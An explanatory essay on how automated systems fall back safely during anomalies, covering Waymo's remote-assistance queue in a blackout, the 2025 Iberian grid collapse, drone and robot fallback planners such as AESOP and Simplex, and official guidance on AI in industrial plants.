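A small rise in requests can make a harmless queue unmanageable. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people answer requests and each request takes two minutes on average. Together they can answer five a minute, and if requests keep arriving faster than that, the queue keeps growing. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven driverless-car companies, including Waymo, all refused to disclose how often their staff help.

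If *λ* is the number of requests a minute, *c* the number of staff and *h* the average handling time in minutes, the load on the staff is

ρ = λh / c

As long as the load is below 1, the average wait is

W = P × h / (c(1 − ρ))

where *P* is the chance that everyone is busy when a request arrives. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that some take much longer than others.

| Requests a minute | Load | Chance that everyone is busy | Average wait for an answer |
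|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 10% | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 25 seconds |
| 4.5 | 90% | 67% | 80 seconds |
| 4.9 | 98% | 93% | 9 minutes |
| 6 | 120% | Approaches 100% | Keeps growing |

At five requests a minute or more, the average wait never levels off. At six, the queue grows by one car a minute. After an hour, 60 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach a staff member. If requests then fall to three a minute, the staff still need half an hour to clear the queue. A supervisor who saw only the waits in the first two rows would have little reason to expect those in the last two. Waymo's afternoon was similar, with hours of normal operation before the sudden backlog.

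The queue cannot contain more cars than the fleet has, so it stops growing once most of them are stationary. Before that, stalled cars can cause more requests by blocking other cars. Smith noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who answer requests strictly in order may spend two minutes on a car that cannot move until the one in front of it does.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio can work when cars need help at different times, but a blackout causes the same problem in many of them at once, as ice did in the three speed probes on Air France 447. More staff would help only up to a point. In the example, 13 people could keep up with six requests a minute, but a larger blackout would overwhelm them too.

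A better remedy is to stop cars from asking the same question hundreds of times. Once one person has confirmed that the power is out across a district, every car there can use the answer. Waymo made roughly this change. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. If this cut the requests in the example from six a minute to four, the average wait would settle at 25 seconds with the same ten people.

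### Asking for help or acting alone

The main argument for asking for help is that people know things the car does not. After the Cruise collision, the remote staff could tell from a few seconds of video and sound what the software had missed. During the blackout, police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that followed the four-way-stop rule could have driven against an officer's signal. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A person looking at the camera images would probably have recognized an officer's raised hand.

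But a remote assistant may be late, out of reach or wrong. Markey's office describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. The office also worries about transmission delays, which at Waymo are typically 150 milliseconds one way for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. In the blackout, the queue for help mattered far more, since even a one-minute wait is 400 times as long as a 150-millisecond delay.

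The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark traffic light. But Waymo has not published how many of them followed a confirmation from staff, so we cannot tell how safe the cars would have been acting alone.

How a car behaves while it waits for help matters more than whether it asks. The Cruise car's best option was to stand still until somebody had looked underneath, and any car that has hit a person it can no longer locate should wait without a time limit. A Waymo car stopped in a junction does more harm the longer it stays, so its request should have a time limit. After perhaps 30 seconds without an answer, it could cross if the junction was clear and nobody was directing traffic, or otherwise pull over out of the way.

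Much of this fallback already exists. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull off the road if they cannot reach remote staff in time. A long queue for help leaves a car stuck at a junction just as a broken connection does, so the same response would suit both. Parking also gives the remote helper time to understand the problem, which the pilots of Air France 447 did not have when their autopilot disconnected.

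### What regulators did in 2026

California adopted new rules on 28 April. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. City officials had complained that Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case during the blackout. Emergency officials can also declare an area closed, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out. Companies must report immobilized vehicles and describe how quickly remote staff respond in their safety case for driverless operation.

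The two-minute rule gives the cars some of the outside information they lacked in December, without each car having to request it. But a car stuck in a jam cannot follow a message to leave, so the rule works best if officials act early.

In a March letter, Markey (2026) urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate remote assistance. In July the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told the industry to fix a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. He called the inability to deal with emergency scenes a functional insufficiency, the term Koopman had used for the Cruise crash (Carrier Management, 2026).

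On 17 November, the state ordered Waymo off California's freeways after several encounters with construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). In another incident, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the United States (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

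California's regulation defines an imminent hazard as a condition that is substantially likely to lead to severe injury unless the state restricts operations before it has finished investigating. The state therefore has its own default for problems it does not yet understand, which is to restrict operations while it investigates. Applying that default here caused fairly little disruption, because the cars could still carry passengers on local roads.

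### What the incidents can show about an attack

Nobody attacked the cars in either incident, but a traffic light without power looks the same to a car whether a fire, a storm or a saboteur cut the supply. In a blackout caused by sabotage, the cars would have sent the same requests and the same queue would have formed. Any widespread disturbance can therefore lead hundreds of cars to take a precaution that is sensible for one car but causes an obstruction when they all take it together. Electrical equipment caused a similar problem in the Iberian blackout of 2025, when many devices disconnected at once to protect themselves.

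Neither incident shows how the cars would cope with false information, because the lights really were dark and the woman was under the car. The Cruise software misjudged where she was from genuine sensor data, which shows that its reasoning could fail but not how easily someone could make it fail on purpose. Because an opponent, unlike a fire, can choose the moment, one bad evening also can't show how much spare capacity a company would need against a deliberate attack.

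Waymo's regional blackout marking helps whatever the cause of the outage, but it makes the whole fleet depend on one piece of information. If someone marks the wrong district, by mistake or deliberately, every car there could become less cautious at once. The company could require two independent signs of an outage before marking a district, such as the utility's outage map and the cars' own images of unlit traffic lights. Each car should still check the light in front of it, since some junctions in a blacked-out district may have power.

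## The Iberian blackout of 2025: protective disconnections that spread

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity, affecting 55 million people (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). Seconds earlier, wind and solar plants across Spain had disconnected themselves from the grid, many of them because the voltage was too high. Each disconnection protected one plant's equipment but raised the voltage for the others. Waymo's cars obstructed one another in a similar way at dark traffic lights, but over hours rather than seconds.

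### Why a generator disconnects itself

Excessive voltage can break down insulation and burn out electronics. A generator therefore has a protective relay, which disconnects it if the voltage stays above a set limit for longer than a set time. The relay doesn't need to detect whether a broken controller or a saboteur caused the high voltage, because the damage depends only on how high the voltage is and how long it lasts.

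However, the grid needs its plants to tolerate moderately high voltage. Spain's main network has a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV) and an upper limit of 435 kV, compared with a limit of 420 kV in Portugal. Bialek explains that a Spanish plant's protection should not disconnect it below 435 kV.

Losing a power plant can raise the voltage because of reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Coils, such as those in motors, absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while capacitors supply it and raise the voltage. A power line supplies a fairly constant amount of reactive power but absorbs more as it carries more current, so a lightly loaded line tends to raise the voltage.

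Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When such a plant disconnects, the grid loses that absorption, and the lines that carried the plant's power become more lightly loaded. Both effects raise the voltage.

### From the oscillations to the blackout

The main account of the blackout is the 472-page final report of a 49-member expert panel, which ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published in March 2026. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) summarises the report.

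Half an hour before the collapse, voltage and power flows began to swing. The first episode started at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes. In *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, traced it to one solar plant in Badajoz and thought a control malfunction was likely. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a familiar pattern in which Iberian generators swing against those in eastern Europe.

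Operators followed established procedure by reconnecting idle lines and reducing exports to France, which stopped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had lowered the voltage. Each step was a reasonable response to the oscillations, but together they raised the voltage. Red Eléctrica then called up a gas plant in Andalusia to help control the voltage, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start.

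At 12:32 the voltage was still within Spain's limits. The table shows the next 90 seconds. It combines Power Magazine's account with reactive power figures, in megavars (Mvar), that *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) takes from the final report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW, so they absorb about 100 Mvar less |
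| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation and 165 Mvar of absorption |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
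| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the system collapses |

Smaller plants added to the losses, and some rooftop solar systems also disconnected on high voltage, so the buildings beneath them drew more power from the grid. In all, Spain lost about 2,500 MW of generation, or roughly a tenth of its demand, before its grid separated from Europe's. Digital Substation puts the load lost in the blackout at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, which was all the demand in both countries.

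Operators could do little in the final minute. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a press briefing, shows that only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, and Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

The automatic defences worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. When generation falls short of demand, the grid's frequency drops and automatic equipment disconnects customers to restore the balance. This response suits an ordinary shortage, but it also reduces the current in the lines, and Albustami and Taha list it among the changes that can raise the voltage.

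### Plants that disconnected too early

At least ten disconnections did not comply with the requirements, according to Digital Substation. Some relays had limits set too low. Others lacked the delay that would have let a brief spike pass, or measured the voltage somewhere other than the plant's connection to the grid.

When the transformer at Granada disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, well below Spain's limit. The relay was probably responding to a higher voltage on the plants' side of the transformer. If so, it may have protected equipment from a real overvoltage that the grid operator could not see.

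The Badajoz disconnections are harder to judge because the voltage measurements fall on both sides of the 435 kV limit. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) gives the last control-system readings at one substation as 434.0 kV where the plants connected and about 430 kV on the main bars. A faster instrument showed 435.4 kV, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) notes that the loss of generation might already have affected that reading.

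Other cases may never be settled, so the count of ten is a minimum. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that missing fault records prevented it from identifying why some units disconnected.

Between 11:04 and 11:09 on the morning of the blackout, transformers supplying the railways disconnected at two sites in Zaragoza, although the grid voltage was within range. Red Eléctrica later called this a possible prelude to what happened elsewhere. The panel now recommends a check after every unexpected generator disconnection, even when it causes no trouble, much as American nuclear regulators require a review after an unscheduled shutdown.

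Red Eléctrica blamed power plants for failing to control the voltage, while the utilities blamed Red Eléctrica's planning. The panel did not assign liability, but its findings partly support both sides, since plants fell short of their obligations and the operator relied on reactors that had to be switched manually, with little time to do so.

### The cyberattack question

On the afternoon of the blackout, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said the government was not ruling out any hypothesis, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025). News agencies meanwhile reported a "rare atmospheric phenomenon", citing the Portuguese grid operator, REN. REN later said the statement had been wrongly attributed to it.

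The next day, Red Eléctrica provisionally ruled out a cyberattack, saying it had found no intrusion in its control systems. This evidence was useful but limited, because other companies ran the power plants that disconnected first. Spain's cybersecurity agency and its intelligence service set out to collect information from those companies too, and the High Court said it would open its own investigation.

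In mid-May, Spain in English's *Spanish government rules out that a cyberattack caused nationwide blackout* (2025) reported that the government had ruled out a cyberattack on the grid operator but still did not know the cause. The full government inquiry followed on 17 June, after more than 75 people had examined the grid operator, regional control centres and power plants. La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report on the causes of the blackout* (2025) quotes energy minister Sara Aagesen as saying that investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack at any level. They did find security weaknesses, but no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

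Modern Power Systems states the conclusion more narrowly, as ruling out an attack at the operator's facilities and "the power plants analysed". In October, ENTSO-E board chair Damian Cortinas told Reuters that nothing in the expert panel's findings indicated an attack either (Insurance Journal, 2025).

These inquiries cannot exclude an intrusion at a plant that nobody examined, and the missing fault records leave some gaps. But they found no attack, and the final report explains the rising voltage without one, through measured changes in output, known operating rules and switching decisions that operators recorded.

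### Restoring power before the cause was known

Grid operators began restoring power before they had any of these answers. In Spain they brought in power through the lines from France and Morocco and used black starts, in which a power plant starts without outside power. Portugal began with black starts at two plants and received support from Spain at 6:36 pm.

These steps suit almost any cause because operators can take them in small stages. They energise a few lines, connect enough customers to match the available generation, and check that voltage and frequency are steady before adding more. If a section fails, they can isolate it and try again. Several attempts failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators re-energised those areas from neighbouring ones. Broken voice links and solar generation that operators could not control made the work harder.

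By 10 pm, 421 of Spain's 680 substations were working again and the grid was meeting 43 percent of expected demand. Portugal's network was fully restored by 12:22 am, roughly 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's by about 4 am, roughly 16 hours after it. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the expert panel first met on 12 May, almost two weeks later.

Restoring power before anyone had ruled out an intruder carried some risk, since remote commands might not have been trustworthy. But the decision was easier than the one to restart the Saudi refinery after its unexplained shutdown, because hospitals were running on generators and every hour without power did harm, whatever the cause. The cause mattered more in the following weeks, when operators had to decide how much voltage control to keep available to prevent another blackout.

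### Safety for one plant and for the grid

A protective response that is safe for one device can be dangerous when many devices share it, if each use worsens the condition that triggers the others and nothing counteracts the effect quickly enough. A single solar plant does little harm when it disconnects from a grid with plenty of spare voltage control.

A small difference in how much each disconnection raises the voltage can determine whether disconnections spread. Suppose ten plants have disconnection limits at 1 kV intervals from 431 to 440 kV, and a disturbance raises the voltage to 431 kV, so the first plant disconnects. If each disconnection adds 0.8 kV, the voltage rises to 431.8 kV and the second plant stays connected. If each adds 1.2 kV, the voltage reaches 432.2 kV, the second plant disconnects, and the rest follow. The voltage is 441.8 kV when the tenth plant disconnects.

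The tenth plant is right to disconnect, because the voltage really is above its limit, but the nine earlier disconnections created most of that danger. Changing only the last plant's behaviour would put its equipment at risk without saving the grid. Preventing the early disconnections or reducing the voltage rise from each would work better. If the remaining plants and reactors could offset a third of each 1.2 kV rise, only the first plant would disconnect.

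The main objection to keeping plants connected is that high voltage can destroy them. This danger was real in Spain. A passage from the final report, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026), puts the voltage above 110 percent of nominal for 16 seconds. A plant with a burnt-out transformer cannot help restore the grid, and replacing the transformer can take far longer than the blackout lasted.

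This justifies keeping the relays, but not setting them to trip at a lower voltage than the equipment needs. If a plant can safely withstand 440 kV for several seconds, disconnecting it at 425 kV gives its equipment no useful protection and takes support away from the grid. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel advises grid operators to check the voltage limits and minimum delays of generators and the transformers that connect them, and to match these settings to what the equipment can withstand. The panel also wants small solar systems to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage.

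Better relay settings would not be enough, because a voltage that keeps rising will eventually exceed any safe limit. The panel therefore recommends that Spain keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV. Under the existing rules, the network could reach 435 kV, but some plants had to stay connected only up to that voltage, which left no margin. The panel also recommends automatic switching of shunt reactors and emergency plans that respond to fast changes in voltage as well as to falling frequency.

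The most useful change may be to have wind and solar plants control voltage themselves. These plants would absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises, whatever the cause, which helps prevent the high voltage that makes plants disconnect. Portugal and Great Britain already do this, according to Bialek. A plant at full output has no capacity left to do so, but most plants run below full output most of the time. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that Spain's operator had identified the shortfall before the blackout and was waiting for regulators to approve new requirements.

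## Robot experiments that keep several fallbacks open

Just before the Iberian blackout, grid operators still had reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but no time to connect them. A fast-moving robot can face the same problem if it carries on while working out what an odd observation means, because its safe landing places may be out of reach by the time it knows. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a drone controller built to prevent this. When AESOP detects something unfamiliar, it flies the drone so that every fallback available at that moment stays available until a slower analysis finishes.

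### A fast check and a slow one

AESOP starts from a record of ordinary flights. An object detector turns each camera image into a short text, such as "a drill on the ground". A small language model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar meanings get similar values. In flight, the controller compares the latest embedding *e* with every stored one *eᵢ*. The simplest score is

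s = −max (*eᵢ* · *e*) / (‖*eᵢ*‖ ‖*e*‖)

The fraction is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and falls as they diverge, so a high score means the record contains nothing similar. In most tests, Sinha and colleagues set the alarm so that 95 percent of ordinary scenes scored below it. About one ordinary scene in 20 therefore causes a false alarm, which would be far too many if each alarm ended the flight.

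An alarm only starts the second stage, however. A larger language model receives the description, the robot's task and the list of fallbacks, and reasons in writing about whether the scene is dangerous. It then either clears the robot to carry on or selects a fallback. Unlike the methods based on logs and probabilities, neither stage looks for the cause of the anomaly.

### Steering so that the fallbacks stay in reach

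Each fallback is a region where the robot can remain safely, such as the ground in an open field. The planner repeatedly calculates one path to the goal and one to each fallback it is keeping open. It uses two time limits: *K* is the longest expected wait for the slow model, and *T*, which must be longer, is the time allowed for reaching a fallback. Three conditions tie the paths together:

1. Each recovery path must end in its region within time *T*.
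2. All the paths, including the one to the goal, must begin with the same command.
3. The recovery paths must share all their commands for the first *K* seconds.

The second condition ensures that an ordinary step towards the goal never removes the last fallback. The third lets the robot begin to recover, usually by slowing down, before it knows where it will end up.

The table compares three planners on one simulated delivery drone. The drone can fly at up to 1.5 metres per second in each direction. Two grassy fields lie near the 8-metre mark of its course, and a rooftop and a parking lot lie near the 3-metre mark. The slow model may take 1.5 seconds, and the drone must reach a fallback within about 4 seconds of the alarm.

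| Time | Planner with no recovery paths | Planner that ignores the delay | AESOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s: the fast check raises an alarm | Continues to the goal | Has paths to the fields but continues to the goal | Keeps the fields in reach |
| 3.0 to 4.5 s: the slow model is working | Leaves the fields behind | Replaces the paths to the fields with paths to the roof and parking lot | Slows down and descends |
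| 4.5 s: the answer is to land in a field | Cannot get there and crash-lands | Cannot get there and crash-lands | Turns towards the field |
| 7.1 s at the latest | | | Has landed in the field |

The middle planner comes from *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023). It always has a fallback, but the fallback can change while the slow model is still processing the old list. The general idea is older. In *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019), Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes drove an automated vehicle through a left turn that might be icy. Their controller kept an emergency path available by approaching the turn more cautiously than the planned route required.

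### Success rates and delays

In 500 simulated flights with a hazard at a random moment, AESOP reached the fallback chosen by the language model every time. The planner that ignored the delay in the model's answer did so in 23 percent of flights, and the planner with no recovery paths in 15 percent. AESOP's perfect score follows from the design, because the simulated answer always arrived in time and the drone always knew its position. The score measures only whether the drone reached the chosen region, not whether the choice was right.

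Sinha and colleagues tested the choices separately, using written scenes for an air taxi. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89 percent of the dangerous scenes and 10 percent of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 did so in 82 and 28 percent. In another simulation, the best fast check caught 95 percent of anomalies. If the 95 and 89 percent rates applied to the same flights, the system would respond to about 85 percent of hazards (0.95 × 0.89) and miss roughly one in seven, despite the planner's perfect record.

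The real drone had to land on a red box among clutter such as a bicycle tyre and a football. Its fallbacks were to land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. It went to the blue box when another drone occupied the red one, and hovered when both were occupied. When it encountered an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, it slowed down until the language model classified the keyboard as harmless, then landed as planned.

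The fast check took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's computer. GPT-3.5, queried over the internet, took 3.1 seconds on average, and GPT-4 took 18.9. The drone planned only 10 seconds ahead, so it could not have used GPT-4, the more accurate model. Sinha and colleagues set *K* at 4.3 seconds because 95 percent of 500 test queries were answered within that time. During the flights, no answer came late, but about one in 20 would be expected to.

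These language models are old, but *AutoAgent0* (2026), which describes a supervisor for driving software, reports that newer ones still take seconds to choose a manoeuvre. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) avoids this delay by turning a language model's past decisions into a decision tree, a simple program that chose correctly in 18 or 19 of 20 new layouts without a language model running. Hand-written rules did equally well, although the robot reached its goal in about 10% less time with the tree.

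### The Simplex architecture

An older design, the Simplex architecture, has one fallback that engineers can check thoroughly. A complex controller does the normal work, a simple safety controller serves as the fallback, and a decision module switches between them. Engineers now often call this approach run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) presents it as a possible way to certify advanced controllers that cannot meet current verification standards on their own.

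The decision module switches to the safety controller when the machine is about to leave its recoverable states, the states from which that controller can still keep it safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one test for this, which predicts what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more step and the safety controller then took over.

Suppose a cart is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared and gets a new command every 0.1 seconds. If the complex controller accelerates at 1 metre per second squared for one more step, the cart travels 0.21 metres and reaches 2.1 metres per second. It then needs 2.1² / (2 × 2), or 1.10 metres, to stop. The module should therefore switch if the wall is less than about 1.31 metres away.

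The recoverable region is harder to calculate for a machine with many moving parts. If designers underestimate it, the module interrupts normal work needlessly, and if they overestimate it, the module switches too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this estimate as the main constraint on a safe switch. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the module can also return control to the complex controller once the machine is stable.

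The trigger does not depend on why the complex controller gave a dangerous command, so a fault and an attack lead to the same switch in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018). But both controllers in that design receive the same sensor data. If the sensor reports that the wall is 3 metres away when it is really 1 metre away, the module does not switch. The waterworks' timetable box avoids this problem because it does not use the pressure reading.

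Simplex also needs a limit that engineers can write down. A burning landing pad might not break any speed or distance limit, so a Simplex module might let a drone land on it. AESOP's language models can recognise the fire, but nobody can verify them as thoroughly as a simple braking routine. A drone could use both, with the language model choosing among fallbacks and a Simplex module enforcing the physical limits.

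### Failure detection in robot models

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) reports that these robots succeed on 80 to 90 percent of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 percent at new ones. The paper presents a detector that uses the network's internal activity to estimate whether the robot is failing. After an alarm, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over.

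On new simulated tasks, the better version of the detector scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But this result uses the highest score from each whole run, so an alarm raised after the robot has dropped a pot counts as much as one raised before. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues trained a failure detector on the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that it would learn the warning signs instead of the aftermath. They counted only alarms raised by the time of the failure. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent, the detector caught between 26 and 48 percent of failures on new tasks, while random alarms would catch about 20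 percent. The lowest figure came from the real robot, so early warning outside simulation is still weak.

On new tasks, the false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit in 40 to 86 percent of the runs for which the method approved a threshold, compared with at most 21 percent for older methods. In 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target, the method approved no threshold. This outcome is useful because the owner learns before deployment that the detector cannot meet the requirement.

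The reliability of an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails, just as the floodgate operator's conclusion depended on the starting probability. Suppose a detector catches 60 percent of failures and also raises an alarm in 20 percent of successful runs. If half of all runs fail, 75 percent of alarms are right, but if only 5 percent fail, 14 percent are. As a robot improves, most of its alarms will therefore be false, and its operators may start to dismiss them, as pilots do with terrain warnings. This is a reason to start with a less disruptive response, such as slowing down, rather than an immediate shutdown.

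Both detectors learn from failed runs, which *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes can be costly and unsafe to collect. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) works without failed runs by checking whether the network's internal activity has moved away from what it was during training, and whether successive plans contradict each other.

Researchers have tested recovery less than detection. Podolinsky and colleagues showed a robot pausing before a bad grasp, moving closer to a mushroom and picking it up, but they did not measure how often such corrections work.

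### When the sensor data may be false

Neither the AESOP trials nor the tests of the two detectors included deliberate manipulation. The closest cases were AESOP's simulated driving scenes with a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. Such scenes have confused real driving systems by accident. They test whether a robot can interpret strange but genuine images, which is a different problem from recognising false data.

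AESOP's slow model would be poorly placed to detect false data, however long it reasoned, because it works from the same object descriptions as the fast check. If the object detector misses an obstacle, that obstacle is missing from the input to both stages. In the driving scenes, the detector often made errors on the simulated images. The best text-based fast check was right 70 percent of the time with the detector's raw descriptions and 94 percent of the time with descriptions the researchers had corrected.

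The planner also needs to know where the robot is. The laboratory drone got its position mainly from motion-capture equipment in the room, and a blind spot above the blue box made the drone jump slightly before landing. Outdoors, a false satellite position could shift every planned path at once, including the recovery paths.

*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) deals with deliberate deception. In its example, false satellite data make a drone appear higher than it is, so it descends. The recovery program detects that the reported height does not match the commands the drone has been following. It then replaces the reading with a height predicted by a physical model and returns the drone to a safe altitude, faster and more accurately than earlier methods.

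This check, like the floodgate's water-level scale, uses information from outside the suspect sensor. But a strong downdraught could also make the true height differ from the model's prediction, and trusting the model would then be a mistake. A separate height sensor, such as a downward-facing laser, could show whether the suspect sensor or the model is right. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilient machines, lists reliable performance under attack as a major research challenge for autonomous vehicles.

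### When no fallback is safe

AESOP's guarantee assumes that the robot can reach at least one fallback and that the fallback regions are safe. The planner checks whether the drone can reach a field, but only the language model assesses whether people are standing in it. The model can also choose only from the fallbacks that were available when the alarm sounded. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the robot should do if the model's answer is late. A designer could settle that before take-off by naming one fallback, such as the holding zone, for the drone to use if time runs out.

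A later system from the same group, described in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), looks for more fallbacks in advance. A vision-language model picks out possible landing places during normal flight, which takes about 6 seconds. Another model lists possible dangers, such as heat or injured workers. After an alarm, the drone needs only about 0.01 seconds to check a place against that list and 1.3 seconds to plan a path. If it finds no safe path, it tries another landing place, which helps only if one of the places is safe. It can also log which danger ruled out the first place.

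The driving supervisor in *AutoAgent0* often stops the car when it finds no acceptable manoeuvre. The table shows the simulation results as the researchers added the supervisor's parts to the same driving software.

| Setup | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With a rule-based check that rejects unsafe plans | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection of objects, including comparison of camera and lidar | 74.0% | 0.050 |
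| With a choice of recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Rejecting unsafe plans prevented most collisions, but the car finished slightly fewer routes because its only alternative was to brake. Adding recovery manoeuvres let it finish more routes but almost tripled the collisions, which still stayed far below the original level. Whether that extra risk is worth taking depends on what the stopped car is blocking, as it did in San Francisco.

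The researchers also adapted AESOP to these routes, where it lowered the success rate from 63.8 to 48.8 percent, apparently because it intervened so often that the car made little progress. With the larger set of manoeuvres, AESOP reached 61.3 percent, while the researchers' own system reached 83.8. The comparison covers 160 routes, each driven once. AESOP's designers had tested it mainly on drones, so results from a version adapted for cars are weak evidence of how it performs in the air. The fallbacks it was given on the road were mostly places to stop, and keeping several of those open did not help a car that needed to get around an obstacle.

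## What official rules ask of operators and manufacturers

Designers of robot experiments choose the fallbacks themselves, but owners of industrial plants that use AI now have official advice on which ones to prepare. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart published voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Europe has binding rules for machinery, high-risk AI and some automated cars, but they also leave most of the choice of fallbacks to the manufacturer.

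### Fallbacks for AI in industrial plants

The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should set thresholds in advance for when to stop relying on the AI, for example when its output no longer meets performance or safety limits. Their safety and incident procedures should also cover how staff bypass or replace it. At a waterworks where AI sets the pump speed, the owner might return the pump to a fixed timetable if the AI's predicted pressure differs from the measured pressure by more than 0.5 bar for a minute. The guidance doesn't give figures like these.

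It also advises owners to limit how much AI controls equipment without a person involved, because problems can grow before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, safety limits or readings from other sensors should trigger a chance for a person to intervene. The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant.

Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses, and know what to do if the output is wrong. For example, an operator who can hear a pump running has reason to doubt a screen that shows it stopped. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand.

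Owners should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose an AI monitor checks a pump once a minute, or 43,200 times in a 30-day month, and raises a false alarm on one check in 1,000. If the pump has one real problem a month, about 43 of every 44 alarms are false. If each alarm returned the pump to manual control for an hour, staff would spend more than a working week each month on false alarms. To have no more false alarms than real ones, the monitor could raise a false alarm on at most one check in 43,200.

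The guidance recommends recording the AI's decisions under a separate identity from those of people and other machines. At Oldsmar, where staff probably shared passwords, an AI agent using the same account would have been another possible cause of the incident that investigators could not rule out.

### What the guidance leaves open

The agencies do not specify a default response to an anomaly of unknown cause. Their thresholds are based on how well the AI is performing, so they work best when the AI itself has failed. If the pressure sensor has failed or someone has forged its reading, a conventional controller will receive the same 2 bar reading and may respond just as badly as the AI.

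The guidance usually mentions conventional automation and manual control together, but they are very different fallbacks. Returning to conventional automation bypasses errors in the AI model. Manual control can also bypass errors in the sensors, the network and the controller, provided the operator has independent gauges and switches, but it needs staff on site with enough time to act. An owner who cannot tell which part is at fault would need to know beforehand which equipment each fallback shares with the AI.

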